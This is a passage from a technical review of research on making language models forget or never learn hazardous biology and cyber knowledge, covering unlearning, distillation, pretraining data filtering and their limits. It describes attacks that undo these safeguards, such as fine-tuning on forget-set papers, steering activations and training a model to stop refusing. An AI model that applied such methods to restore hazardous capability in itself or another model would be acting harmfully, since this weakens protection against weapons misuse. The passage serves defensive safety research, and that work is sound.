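Other recent work aims at resistance to relearning itself. Xiao and colleagues looked at which directions in activation space unlearning changes. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation in a model's activations, and they encode features that many texts share. Unlearning mostly moves activations along these directions, and fine-tuning on almost any related text moves them back, often by more than 90%. Under simplifying assumptions, Xiao and colleagues derive that the share of the change that fine-tuning reverses along direction $k$ after $T_r$ steps is approximately

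$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T_r),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is here a positive constant. High-variance directions recover within a few steps and low-variance ones take far longer. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant directions before computing the unlearning loss, so that the changes fall mostly on the minor ones.

They combined MCU with RMU and with MLP Breaking, a method related to circuit breaking that makes the outputs of certain layers perpendicular to their original values. Some versions also used CIR, an earlier technique that removes common features from each weight update. The table shows their biology results under the split test, with gradient ascent (ordinary training run in reverse on the forget text) for comparison.

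| Method | MMLU (%) | WMDP-Bio after unlearning (%) | WMDP-Bio after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 64.0 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 56.1 | 29.0 | 69.0 |
| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 46.5 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The result in the last row is far better than anything available in 2024, and the model keeps almost all of its general knowledge. But most of the improvement comes from CIR. Adding MCU to plain RMU changed the result after the attack by about one point. V, the held-out fifth of the 144 biology questions, also has only about 29 questions, so the 3.3-point difference between the last two rows is roughly one question. In cybersecurity, an older technique called sharpness-aware minimization did better than MCU when added to the same base method. MCU did narrow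 the gap between accuracy before and after the attack on two other model families, in some cases by very little, so it probably has a real effect, but the size is uncertain.

The bigger reservation is that the attack used very little text. It made up to 100 passes over the statements in T, which for biology come to about 350 short sentences. Someone trying to restore a model's knowledge of virology could train it on thousands of papers, and would not need to revive the old representations if the papers taught the same facts from scratch. Xiao and colleagues also tried a stronger attack, which pulls the model's activations back toward those of the original, and MCU again resisted it well. But an attacker who already had the original model would have little use for the unlearned one, so this is more a check on the theory than a test against a realistic threat.

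Li, Li and colleagues' method, FDCU, follows from their account of suppressors. It blocks updates to any weight that was not already helping to produce the dangerous answer, and it dampens updates to weights that matter for general knowledge. On Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 30.9% after unlearning and 31.5% after an attack that fine-tuned the model on a random fifth of the forget set. But this attack is probably too weak to tell good methods apart. It raised the gradient-ascent model only from 36.7% to 42.3%, whereas in Xiao and colleagues' test, gradient ascent lost everything it had gained. That comparison is loose because the models differ. CIR also lost less than one point under the same attack.

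In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) survey the field through mid-2026 and distinguish three levels of removal. A method may stop the model from expressing knowledge, weaken its internal representation of that knowledge, or leave a model equivalent to one that never saw the data. They conclude that no method they review reaches the third level, which they consider the minimum for hazardous knowledge. That standard seems right for open weights. For a closed model whose provider controls all fine-tuning and can unlearn again afterwards, suppression that withstands prompts may be enough, though Łucki and colleagues found that carefully adapted jailbreaks could sometimes bypass it too.

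### Distilling into fresh weights

If the old weights are the problem, a developer can train a new network to copy the model's outputs. Lee and colleagues tried this with the same English and Korean models. A randomly initialized network trained to copy the oracle's outputs resisted relearning about as well as the oracle. They then used a teacher that a developer would actually have, the bilingual model after ordinary unlearning. The new network learned English but very little Korean. When fine-tuned, it relearned Korean much more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

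It works because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, and the Korean hidden in the teacher's weights doesn't affect them. The distillation data can even include Korean documents, since the student learns to reproduce the teacher's uninformative predictions about them. The developer therefore doesn't have to sort the pretraining data, which is the most laborious part of filtering.

The quality of the teacher affects how easily the student can be retrained. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the forbidden operations, while a method that trains the model toward maximum uncertainty left 80% and 1.3%. The student of the RMU teacher was noticeably easier to retrain.

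Training a student from scratch costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues also tested a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ scales the noise, and $\alpha$ now sets the amount of damage, from none at 0 to complete replacement at 1. More damage made the removal more robust and the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the compute.

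The results on a realistic model are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model with two billion parameters, and attacked it in seven ways. UNDO slowed the return of WMDP knowledge in every configuration, but accuracy on MMLU fell by nearly five points on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. They attribute this to too little training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used. That is plausible, but these experiments don't show whether a full-length run would close the gap. English and Korean are also easier to separate than dangerous and ordinary virology, where a teacher that predicts harmless papers well may pass on much of what the developer wanted to remove.

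UNDO takes 60 to 80% as much compute as retraining, so it loses most of the savings that made unlearning attractive. The exception is for developers who were going to distill anyway, as many companies already do to turn large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. They only need extra compute to unlearn the teacher first.

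## Keeping knowledge out of the training data

Attacks on unlearned models mostly revive knowledge that is still in the weights. Training on about ten unrelated passages, for example, was enough to undo most of what RMU had done. If the developer removes documents on a subject such as virology before pretraining, the model never learns the subject, and unrelated passages can't teach it. An attacker has to find text that contains the missing facts and train the model on enough of it.

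O'Brien and colleagues call filtering tamper-resistant rather than tamper-robust because they expect that enough good training data would defeat it. They hope it will stop attackers who cannot easily get such data.

Testing this requires pretraining at least two models that differ only in their data, which few groups outside the large companies can afford. By 2025 several companies had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed or how they measured the effect. Open studies of filtering for safety had used models with fewer than two billion parameters. O'Brien's team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained a set of larger models under a compute contract worth $476,000. They released the results in August 2025 and later published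 them at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026.

### How the filter works

The forget domain in *Deep Ignorance* is the knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests. Li and colleagues had released the WMDP-Bio questions along with a "forget set" of 24,453 scientific papers on the same topics and a larger set of papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues used these papers to build a two-stage filter.

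The first stage is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted terms from papers in the forget set and checked that each was relevant to biological risk on its own. The team dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. The list includes "filoviruses" and "viral assembly", but also "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". The filter flags any document that contains two or more terms. This is a plain text search, so it needs little compute and runs on ordinary processors. It let through 91.58% of the pretraining documents without further review.

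On labeled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of those about the forget domain, though roughly half of everything it flagged was harmless. The catch rate is probably lower on the web as a whole, because the only web pages among the forget-domain test documents were ones the blocklist had already flagged. The rest were scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The test therefore could not count misses on web pages that explained the same facts without using any of the listed terms.

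The second stage is a classifier, which reviews the flagged documents and returns the harmless ones to the training data. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labeled documents. Most web text is unlike scientific papers, so they also had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, a threshold low enough to reject documents that look only slightly suspicious.

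Running both stages on all the data took 0.83% as much compute as training one model. About two thirds of that went into generating and labeling examples for the classifier, which a developer would not have to repeat for a larger corpus.

The team focused on two versions of the filter. The "strong filter" used only the blocklist and removed everything it flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak filter" did the same in pretraining but used both the blocklist and the classifier on the annealing documents, removing 4.96% of them.

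### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion of web text and 50 billion in the annealing stage. The filtered models trained on a little of their remaining text twice so that all the models trained for equally long. O'Brien and colleagues also put more scientific text than usual into the annealing data, because filtering could make a measurable difference only if the unfiltered model had learned a fair amount of biology.

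| Model | WMDP-Bio, robust subset (%) | WMDP-Bio, cloze (%) | MMLU (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages on all data | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

On the cloze version, the filtered models score about 25%, which is what guessing would give. On the robust subset they score nine or ten points above chance, so filtering removed only 42% to 50% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The remaining lead may partly reflect real knowledge, from documents the filter missed or from general biology. It may also come partly from clues in the answer options, since O'Brien and colleagues removed only the questions that all three of their test models had guessed. The cloze scores suggest that clues helped, because a model can't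 compare options in that version. But the cloze version is also harder, so a model with patchy knowledge could fail it.

Another possibility was that the filter had removed exam-like text, leaving the models with little practice at multiple-choice questions. To check, the team fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents that had passed the blocklist. Both gained about two points on the robust subset. The gap between them stayed the same, so the filtered model's lower score came from missing knowledge rather than unfamiliarity with the format.

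General ability barely changed. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter lowered it by almost nothing. The weak filter raised the average score, mostly because of a seven-point gain on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Removing virology papers is unlikely to have caused that gain, so differences of a point or two between these models probably mean little. Filtering is more likely to damage knowledge of harmless subjects close to the forget domain, such as vaccine research. O'Brien and colleagues' breakdown of MMLU by subject leaves virology out of both the biology and non-biology scores because it overlaps too much with WMDP-Bio. A developer who wanted to sell the model to hospitals would need to test these nearby subjects separately.

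The unfiltered model was also weak for its size. Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary open-weight model trained on far more text, scored 65% on the robust subset. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a model from learning a modest amount of dangerous knowledge, which is easier than preventing it from learning a lot.

For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, sometimes adding latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's activations to bring out the unwanted knowledge and trains the model not to show it. Before any tampering, neither filtering nor circuit breaking was clearly better. Circuit breaking gave lower scores on multiple-choice questions and held up better when the prompt included 16 solved questions. Filtering gave lower scores on the cloze version and held up better against an automated search for a prompt that would bring out correct answers.

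### Fine-tuning on the missing papers

O'Brien and colleagues' main attack trained each model on the WMDP-Bio forget set, the papers that the filter was built to exclude. They made two passes over the set, or 305 million tokens in total, in about 10,000 steps of 16 passages each. They ran the attack four times on each model. Two runs updated all the weights, and two used LoRA, which takes less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Mixing in Wikipedia text did not make the attack stronger, so they used the forget set alone.

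This attack was longer than any earlier one of its kind that they could find. It processed about 160,000 passages, counting repeats, while previous attempts to fine-tune dual-use biology into models of at least a billion parameters had processed at most 64,000. The text was also close to ideal for an attacker, because Li and colleagues had written the exam questions from papers in the forget set. But the filter had the same advantage, since its blocklist came from those papers. A developer trying to block real weapons knowledge would not have the papers behind the test questions.

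After a small amount of fine-tuning, the model with circuit breaking was back at the baseline. The filtered models also improved, but O'Brien and colleagues report that they were "still noticeably worse" than the baseline model after the whole attack. They conclude that filtering outperformed the existing post-training methods by more than an order of magnitude.

How much knowledge the attack restored depends on what "baseline" means, which their description leaves open. The unfiltered model can also learn from the forget set, so a filtered model could pass the unfiltered model's score at release and still score lower than that model once both had trained on the same papers. The training needed for recovery is measured against the score at release. If the filtered models stayed below that score, restoring the knowledge with this attack would take more than 305 million tokens. If they only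 stayed below an unfiltered model that had also had the extra training, they might have recovered the missing knowledge well before the end. The result is strong evidence that filtering outlasts circuit breaking, but a safety case should not use 300 million tokens as the amount of training needed to undo filtering.

A better attack might also need less training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They expect collecting good text about the dangerous subject to be harder.

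### Harmless fine-tuning and a direct attack on activations

The team repeated the fine-tuning with the same settings on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The circuit-breaking models quickly regained their biology scores, but the filtered models did not improve.

This supports the central claim more clearly than the longer attack does, because encyclopedia articles contain very little of the knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, and they could restore dangerous knowledge in a model protected by circuit breaking without noticing.

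One attack that did work on the filtered models was to change their activations directly while they ran, which requires access to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes at five layers that made the model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes to the rest of the test. This raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze version. They suspect that the changes brought out general tricks for choosing between options. That seems right, because changes tuned on 32 questions can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of others. Some of the improvement on multiple-choice questions after fine-tuning may also come from better guessing rather than recovered knowledge of biology.

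Circuit breaking resisted this attack better on multiple-choice questions. A developer can also combine it with filtering, and models with both safeguards were harder to attack through their activations or with solved examples than models with either one alone. Circuit breaking also kept models from using dangerous text placed in the prompt, which filtering cannot do. This weakness of filtering can be useful with a closed-weight model, because the provider could give approved virologists access to a database of the missing papers instead of training a second model for them.

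### How large the advantage is

In other experiments, filtering also outlasted unlearning, but by a much smaller margin. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, undoing document filtering in a model with 1.8 billion parameters took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing the unlearning method RMU, though filtering individual tokens held up considerably better. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes filtering as substantially more durable than unlearning, yet its filtered models, with up to about a billion parameters, matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers after fine-tuning on only 100,000 to 130,000 tokens.

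That is thousands of times less text than O'Brien and colleagues used, but the measures are very different. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on educational web pages, then used medical papers for the attack. A model can quickly lower its loss on these papers by picking up their vocabulary and format, so matching an unfiltered model's loss is probably much easier than matching its knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also much smaller, and the filtered domain was medicine as a whole.

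*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct challenge. Based on short attacks on the released *Deep Ignorance* models, it argues that filtering may have added little or no tamper resistance, although it limits its conclusion about the recovery gap to the runs tested. This argument does not affect the result with harmless fine-tuning, which concerns whether there was knowledge to recover, not how fast a model learns.

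### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published a filtering experiment in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. They trained models in pairs, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of documents.

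The researchers spent much of their effort on recognizing harmful documents and compared six methods, ranging from a text search for the names of sensitive items to using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to classify each document. Sonnet scored highest on test documents, with an F1 of 0.96. F1 combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and the maximum is 1. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model, which scored 0.94.

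These scores were a poor guide to how well a filter worked. Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents, so they made some by asking Claude to answer harmful and harmless exam questions. When they combined the small classifier with a second check by a prompted model, the type of classifier that had scored best, the filter slightly increased the trained model's accuracy on the dangerous questions. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones. If so, a developer can't validate a filter by testing its classifier alone. The reliable test is to train a model on the filtered data and test its knowledge, which means paying for the training run before finding out whether the filter works.

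The small classifier on its own did better. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% relative reduction, because they count only the accuracy above the 25% that guessing would give:

$$\frac{(33.7-25)-(30.8-25)}{33.7-25}=\frac{8.7-5.8}{8.7}=\frac{2.9}{8.7}\approx 33\%.$$

Accuracy itself fell by 2.9 points, about 9% of its original value. Subtracting chance is reasonable, but small errors can change the percentage a lot when the model starts only slightly above chance. An error of half a point in the 2.9 would change the 33% by about six percentage points. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* cut accuracy on the full WMDP-Bio set from 52.8% to 39.9%, a 46% reduction by the same formula.

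Anthropic's unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to lose. Its score of 33.7% is well below the 46% that anyone can get on the biology questions by always picking the longest answer. The filter caused no significant loss on the general tests, which covered natural science, code and prose, though the results for mathematics were noisy. Chen and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that filtering reduces what a model knows, but it does not show how long the reduction lasts, because they left trying to fine-tune the knowledge back in to future work.

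### Why facts are easier to remove than behavior

Filtering has been much less successful at changing how models behave. Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues (not the WMDP team) compared filtered and unfiltered models after safety training and found that the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack. Both groups suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behavior to avoid it.

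O'Brien and colleagues then attacked two of Maini's 1.7-billion-parameter models, one filtered and one unfiltered. They fine-tuned both for five passes over 3,900 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and the filtered model was only slightly more resistant. When they used prompts that showed the model examples of compliance before the real request, the filtered model was substantially more vulnerable on average. Circuit breaking worked on both.

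The results fit their explanation that filtering can block precise facts but not propensities. To restore a fact about a virus, an attacker has to give the model that fact, and a thousand other facts about viruses may not help. To restore compliance with harmful requests, the attacker only has to show the model a few examples of the kind of answer to give, because it can already follow instructions and continue a pattern. It learned these abilities from almost all of its training text, so no filter could remove them without ruining the model.

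The explanation also accounts for why filtering can backfire. Safety training teaches a model to recognize and refuse harmful requests, and a model that has seen little harmful text may be worse at recognizing them. Keeping a model ignorant of virology, by contrast, doesn't depend on its ability to recognize harmful requests.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The experiments on biology and on harmful requests used models of different sizes, different filters and different measures of success, so the type of content may not explain all of the contrast. O'Brien and colleagues also caution that results from models this small may not extend to large ones. A direct test would filter both kinds of content out of the same corpus and attack the resulting models in the same way. Until someone does that, a developer can reasonably cite filtering as evidence that a model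 lacks certain facts, but not that it will refuse to help.

### Why teaching false facts failed

Adding wrong facts to the training data might make a model harder to retrain than only leaving facts out. Researchers at Anthropic had already changed what a model treated as true by fine-tuning it on invented documents. O'Brien and colleagues applied this idea to dangerous biology, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the forget set in two ways. A subtle version replaced numbers, organisms, genes and technical terms with wrong ones that a layperson would find plausible. A blunt version replaced the content with out-of-place high-school cell biology, which left the text partly nonsensical. They then mixed these documents into the annealing data of models trained with the strong filter.

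The false documents slightly slowed the fine-tuning attack as measured by multiple-choice questions. They did not help on the other measures, and they often raised the models' WMDP-Bio scores.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models scored higher because the rewritten papers, despite their false statements about viruses, still familiarized them with biological language, which helped them guess from the wording of the answers. They also think the documents failed to create firm false beliefs because Claude had rewritten each one separately. One paper might assign a virus the wrong host and the next a different wrong host, leaving the model with no consistent error to learn. Documents that all repeated the same errors might work better, but someone would have to plan those errors across thousands of papers.

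## The objection that a capable model does not need the missing knowledge

A filter can remove everything its developer wanted removed and still leave a dangerous model, if the model can get the missing knowledge some other way. Critics of filtering make three claims, each of which needs different evidence. The first is that someone can supply the knowledge while the model is running, in a prompt or through a search tool. The second is that a model that reasons well can infer the missing knowledge from related material it did read. The third is that a developer who tries to prevent this by filtering more broadly will make the model much less useful for ordinary science.

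### Reading the missing papers

O'Brien and colleagues tested the easiest case for an attacker, pasting the relevant text into the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP-Bio forget set into 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They asked it for questions that experts could answer from memory and that nonexperts would find hard alone but trivial with the abstract. Each model took the test "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract as well.

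The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well on the open-book test. Circuit breaking, which scrambles text on the subject, made models less able to answer correctly even with the answer in the prompt. The team then fine-tuned the models and also gave them the abstract. No defense withstood this combined attack, including filtering and circuit breaking together. Fine-tuning probably undid the circuit breaking, and the abstract then supplied the information the filter had removed from the training data.

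These questions mostly test reading comprehension. If a nonexpert can easily answer a question after reading the abstract, a model that answers it gives the nonexpert very little help. The experiment shows that a filtered model can still understand a dangerous passage, but not that it could pick the right twenty papers out of thousands, notice where they conflict, and turn them into a procedure that works.

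O'Brien and colleagues add in a footnote that a model offers limited help to an attacker who has a search tool, because the attacker could use the tool without the model. That was a fair point about chatbots that mainly found and summarized text. It is less convincing when applied to people who can find a paper but can't understand it, and the safety thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI are largely about such people.

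Kyle O'Brien, one of the paper's two lead authors, has since changed his mind. In autumn 2026 he wrote that he had relied too much on what chatbots could do in the summer of 2025. As a counterexample, he said that he knows how to code, yet AI agents that run his experiments around the clock still help him enormously. He also worried that the paper had been too optimistic, and that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models.

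*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make its open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before releasing it. For biology, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to alternate between reasoning and browsing the web, because its earlier work had found that browsing substantially improved scores on tests of biological risk. The trained model beat human experts on long written questions but fell short of them at debugging laboratory protocols, even though its training included protocols with planted errors. Search may therefore make up for missing facts more easily than for missing laboratory judgment. But gpt-oss had learned a good deal of biology in pretraining, so the experiment can't cleanly separate what search added from what the model already knew.

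How much a model can learn from a prompt also depends on how much knowledge it is missing. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe models trained only on English text from before 1931, which should contain no computer programs. They showed these models a few Python functions as examples, then gave them a standard programming test with 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved some problems and improved slowly with scale, but they did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web. Every correct program was a simple one-liner or a small change to one of the examples, such as changing a plus sign to a minus sign in an encoding function to decode a cipher.

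A model filtered for dangerous virology starts from a much better position because it still knows cell biology and ordinary laboratory methods, and has read many modern scientific papers on other subjects. The Python result therefore underestimates what such a model could learn from a stack of virology papers, while the open-book test overestimates it because the test is too easy. Nobody has tested the cases in between, where a filtered model would have to find the papers itself and use several at once.

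### What reasoning can recover

People originally worked out every dangerous fact without reading it anywhere, so it seems a sufficiently intelligent model could do the same. Some people therefore expect filtering to fail as models improve, unless developers also remove most of physics, chemistry and biology.

Whether that follows depends on the kind of fact. Let $F$ be a fact that the filter removed, $R$ the training text that remains, $Q$ a question about the fact, and $A$ the model's answer. If the model has no tools and gets no hints beyond the question, then

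$$I(F; A \mid Q) \le I(F; R \mid Q),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is a case of the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. The length of the model's reasoning doesn't appear in it. Reasoning can bring out information about $F$ that is implicit in the remaining text, but it can't create any.

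A model can infer some removed facts from what it still knows. One sample question from WMDP-Bio is about the attributes that a bioterrorist agent needs to be effective. A model with a general knowledge of medicine and history could probably work out a reasonable answer, so deleting every document on the subject would achieve little. Another question is about which mutations consistently appeared when H5N1 influenza began to spread through the air in a mammalian model. The answer comes from the results of particular experiments. A general knowledge of virology might narrow the possibilities, but would be unlikely to determine the answer.

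Scientists found facts of this second kind by doing experiments, which gave them information that no text contained. A model could do the same if it had a laboratory, or a person to carry out its instructions and report back. The inequality would no longer apply, because the answer would depend on more than $R$. But the attacker would have to repeat part of the original research, which is much slower than asking a model that has read the results.

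A developer can't use the inequality to work out how much information the remaining text contains. The text may contain more than it seems to, since citations, reviews and related experiments all hold hints about what was removed. How well models pick up such hints is an empirical question. Models trained on protein and genome sequences raise the same problem, because what they learn from non-viral sequences may carry over to viral ones.

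### Evidence on scattered hints and leftovers

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether a model could piece together censored knowledge from hints spread over many training documents. In one experiment they fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it without writing out any reasoning. In other experiments models worked out the bias of a coin from individual flips, or the definition of a function from pairs of inputs and outputs. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated structures.

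This was good early evidence that removing explicit statements of a fact may not stop a model from learning it. But the task was easier than the one a filtered model would face. A few distances are enough to fix a location, and the model already knew about Paris from pretraining, so it only had to match the unnamed city to a city it had already learned about. A filtered model would have to reconstruct something it had never read about.

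Written reasoning makes it much easier for a model to combine facts it learned separately. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on invented facts, then asked it questions that each required combining two of them. When the two facts came from separate documents, the model did no better than chance if it had to answer immediately, but it could answer if it wrote out the intermediate step. Tests of filtered models that allow only an immediate answer, including the WMDP-Bio test in *Deep Ignorance*, could therefore miss inferences that a reasoning model would make.

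A model can also learn a subject from the little text that a filter misses, which is easy to mistake for inference. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019, it removed web pages that were not in English. About 10 megabytes of French, much of it in phrases quoted on English pages, remained in some 40 gigabytes of text, or about one part in four thousand. GPT-2 still learned to translate French into English, though crudely. It scored 11.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The best system of the time trained without paired translations scored 33.5. GPT-2 scored only 5 when translating English into French.

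The models trained on pre-1931 text also had some knowledge of later events. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus for anachronisms, but a version with 7 billion parameters still had knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The version with 13 billion also had knowledge of some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany afterwards. Those details could not be deduced from the world of 1930, so the models must have learned them from later text, such as a modern introduction to an old book. If a filtered model can supply facts that nobody could deduce, its filter missed some text, and its other successes may not be inferences either.

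### Filtered models that reason

No one appears to have published a controlled test in which a developer pretrains matched models with and without data on a hazardous subject, trains both to reason at length, and compares what they can work out about it. There are a few partial substitutes.

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini is the best known, and people often cite it as a negative result for filtering. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o, and also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. It did not make the same cut for o4-mini. Both are reasoning models, and they do about equally well on general tests of science and mathematics. Wallace and colleagues trained both models to stop refusing and compared them on biology. They expected o4-mini to do better, but the models performed similarly.

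That is weak evidence against filtering. Halving a dataset doesn't remove a subject, since a fact that appears in ten documents will usually still appear in about five. The two models also differed in other ways, so some other advantage of gpt-oss could have hidden a loss in biology. The comparison shows that a modest reduction in biology text is not enough. Wallace and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful reading, that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

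They also gave the model more computation by having several copies answer independently and choosing the most common answer. Adding copies did not improve its scores on tacit knowledge or troubleshooting. Voting can correct occasional mistakes, but it won't help if most copies lack the same fact. This experiment didn't test longer reasoning by a single copy.

A much smaller project tested reasoning from old knowledge more directly. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a model trained on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text and then on more physics texts. Reinforcement learning then taught it to explain why the physics it had learned could not account for observations such as the photoelectric effect. It scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation. The questions supply the observations, so the model has to find a principle that fits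 them, and such principles are the kind of knowledge that reasoning is most likely to recover. However, leftover modern text could raise the score, as could the training rewards, which may steer the model toward explanations that the grader already treats as correct.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training corpus and reinforcement-learning environments but kept general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified these figures.

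The filtered model failed on 19% of tasks, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5%. But it still succeeded on about four in five and did better than the company's previous model. Much of the ability to break into software evidently comes from general skill with software. It may also come partly from cybersecurity text that Moonshot left in the training data. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* describes the removal as covering midtraining and reinforcement learning, which would leave the much larger pretraining corpus untouched.

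### An experiment that would settle it

A group that could afford to pretrain two models of a useful size could answer the question fairly directly. It would choose a harmless subject with many precise facts, such as a branch of medicine, and filter it out of one model's training data. Before filtering, it would add some invented facts to the documents due for removal. If the filtered model reproduced any of them, it would have learned them from text the filter missed.

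The group would then train both models to reason, using the same problems in mathematics, programming and unrelated sciences, and check again that the filtered model had not learned the subject. Specialists would write two sets of test questions. A good student could derive the answers to the first set from the text left after filtering, while the answers to the second would depend on the results of particular experiments. Each model would answer with no written reasoning, then with increasingly long reasoning, always without tools.

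If longer reasoning closed the gap only on the derivable questions, filtering would remain a good defense against recovering experimental detail. If it also closed the gap on the other questions, while the invented facts stayed unknown, then adjacent knowledge would contain far more information than defenders of filtering assume. Repeating the test with a search tool would show how much of the remaining gap a model could close by looking things up. The test would also need a final task that requires a complete plan, because the number of facts a model can recover doesn't show whether it has enough of them to be useful.

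### Why Anthropic did not adopt filtering

If a model can infer a missing subject from related ones, a developer can remove those too, but that makes the model less helpful to people who use it for biology and chemistry. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, said on X in 2026 that this was a main reason the company decided against relying on filtering to prevent chemical and biological misuse.

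Wei said that jailbreaks and theft of the weights would matter much less if a model knew little about dangerous topics, an advantage few other safeguards offer. But Anthropic found that removing only very specific information, such as text directly about chemical and biological weapons, had relatively small effects on what its models could do in those areas. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved them, though probably only by removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. That would make the models much less useful to scientists, and Anthropic wasn't sure the reduction in risk would be worth it.

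He also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had also tried filtering data related to that ability, but this did not give enough assurance. The company preferred its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen users' prompts and the main model's answers. Wei said they gave a high level of protection, could cover different threats, and were easy to update when someone found a new jailbreak. He left open whether filtering might suit other topics where little of the information has legitimate uses, or material such as papers on controlling AI systems.

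Wei's account is compatible with Anthropic's more favorable experiment of 2025, because the filter in that experiment lowered a weak model's score by only a few points. A drop that small could easily make no practical difference in a far more capable model, especially one with tools. Wei gave no figures or details of the models and filters, so outsiders can't check how hard Anthropic tried or how large the losses to ordinary science were.

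Kyle O'Brien, speaking for himself, asked for these details. He wanted to know whether Anthropic had used a simple list of forbidden words or several stages of review, whether its tests resembled textbook questions or real research tasks, and whether it had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He also disputed that the harm to science has to be large.

His first suggestion was to replace the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. O'Brien and colleagues did this with general biology text in the annealing data of the model with the weak filter, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. They reported that this prevented most of the damage to benign knowledge. The evidence is good for high-school and college biology, which they measured, but it doesn't cover the research-level work that Wei was worried about. They also acknowledge that removing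 so much text could have effects that standard tests would miss.

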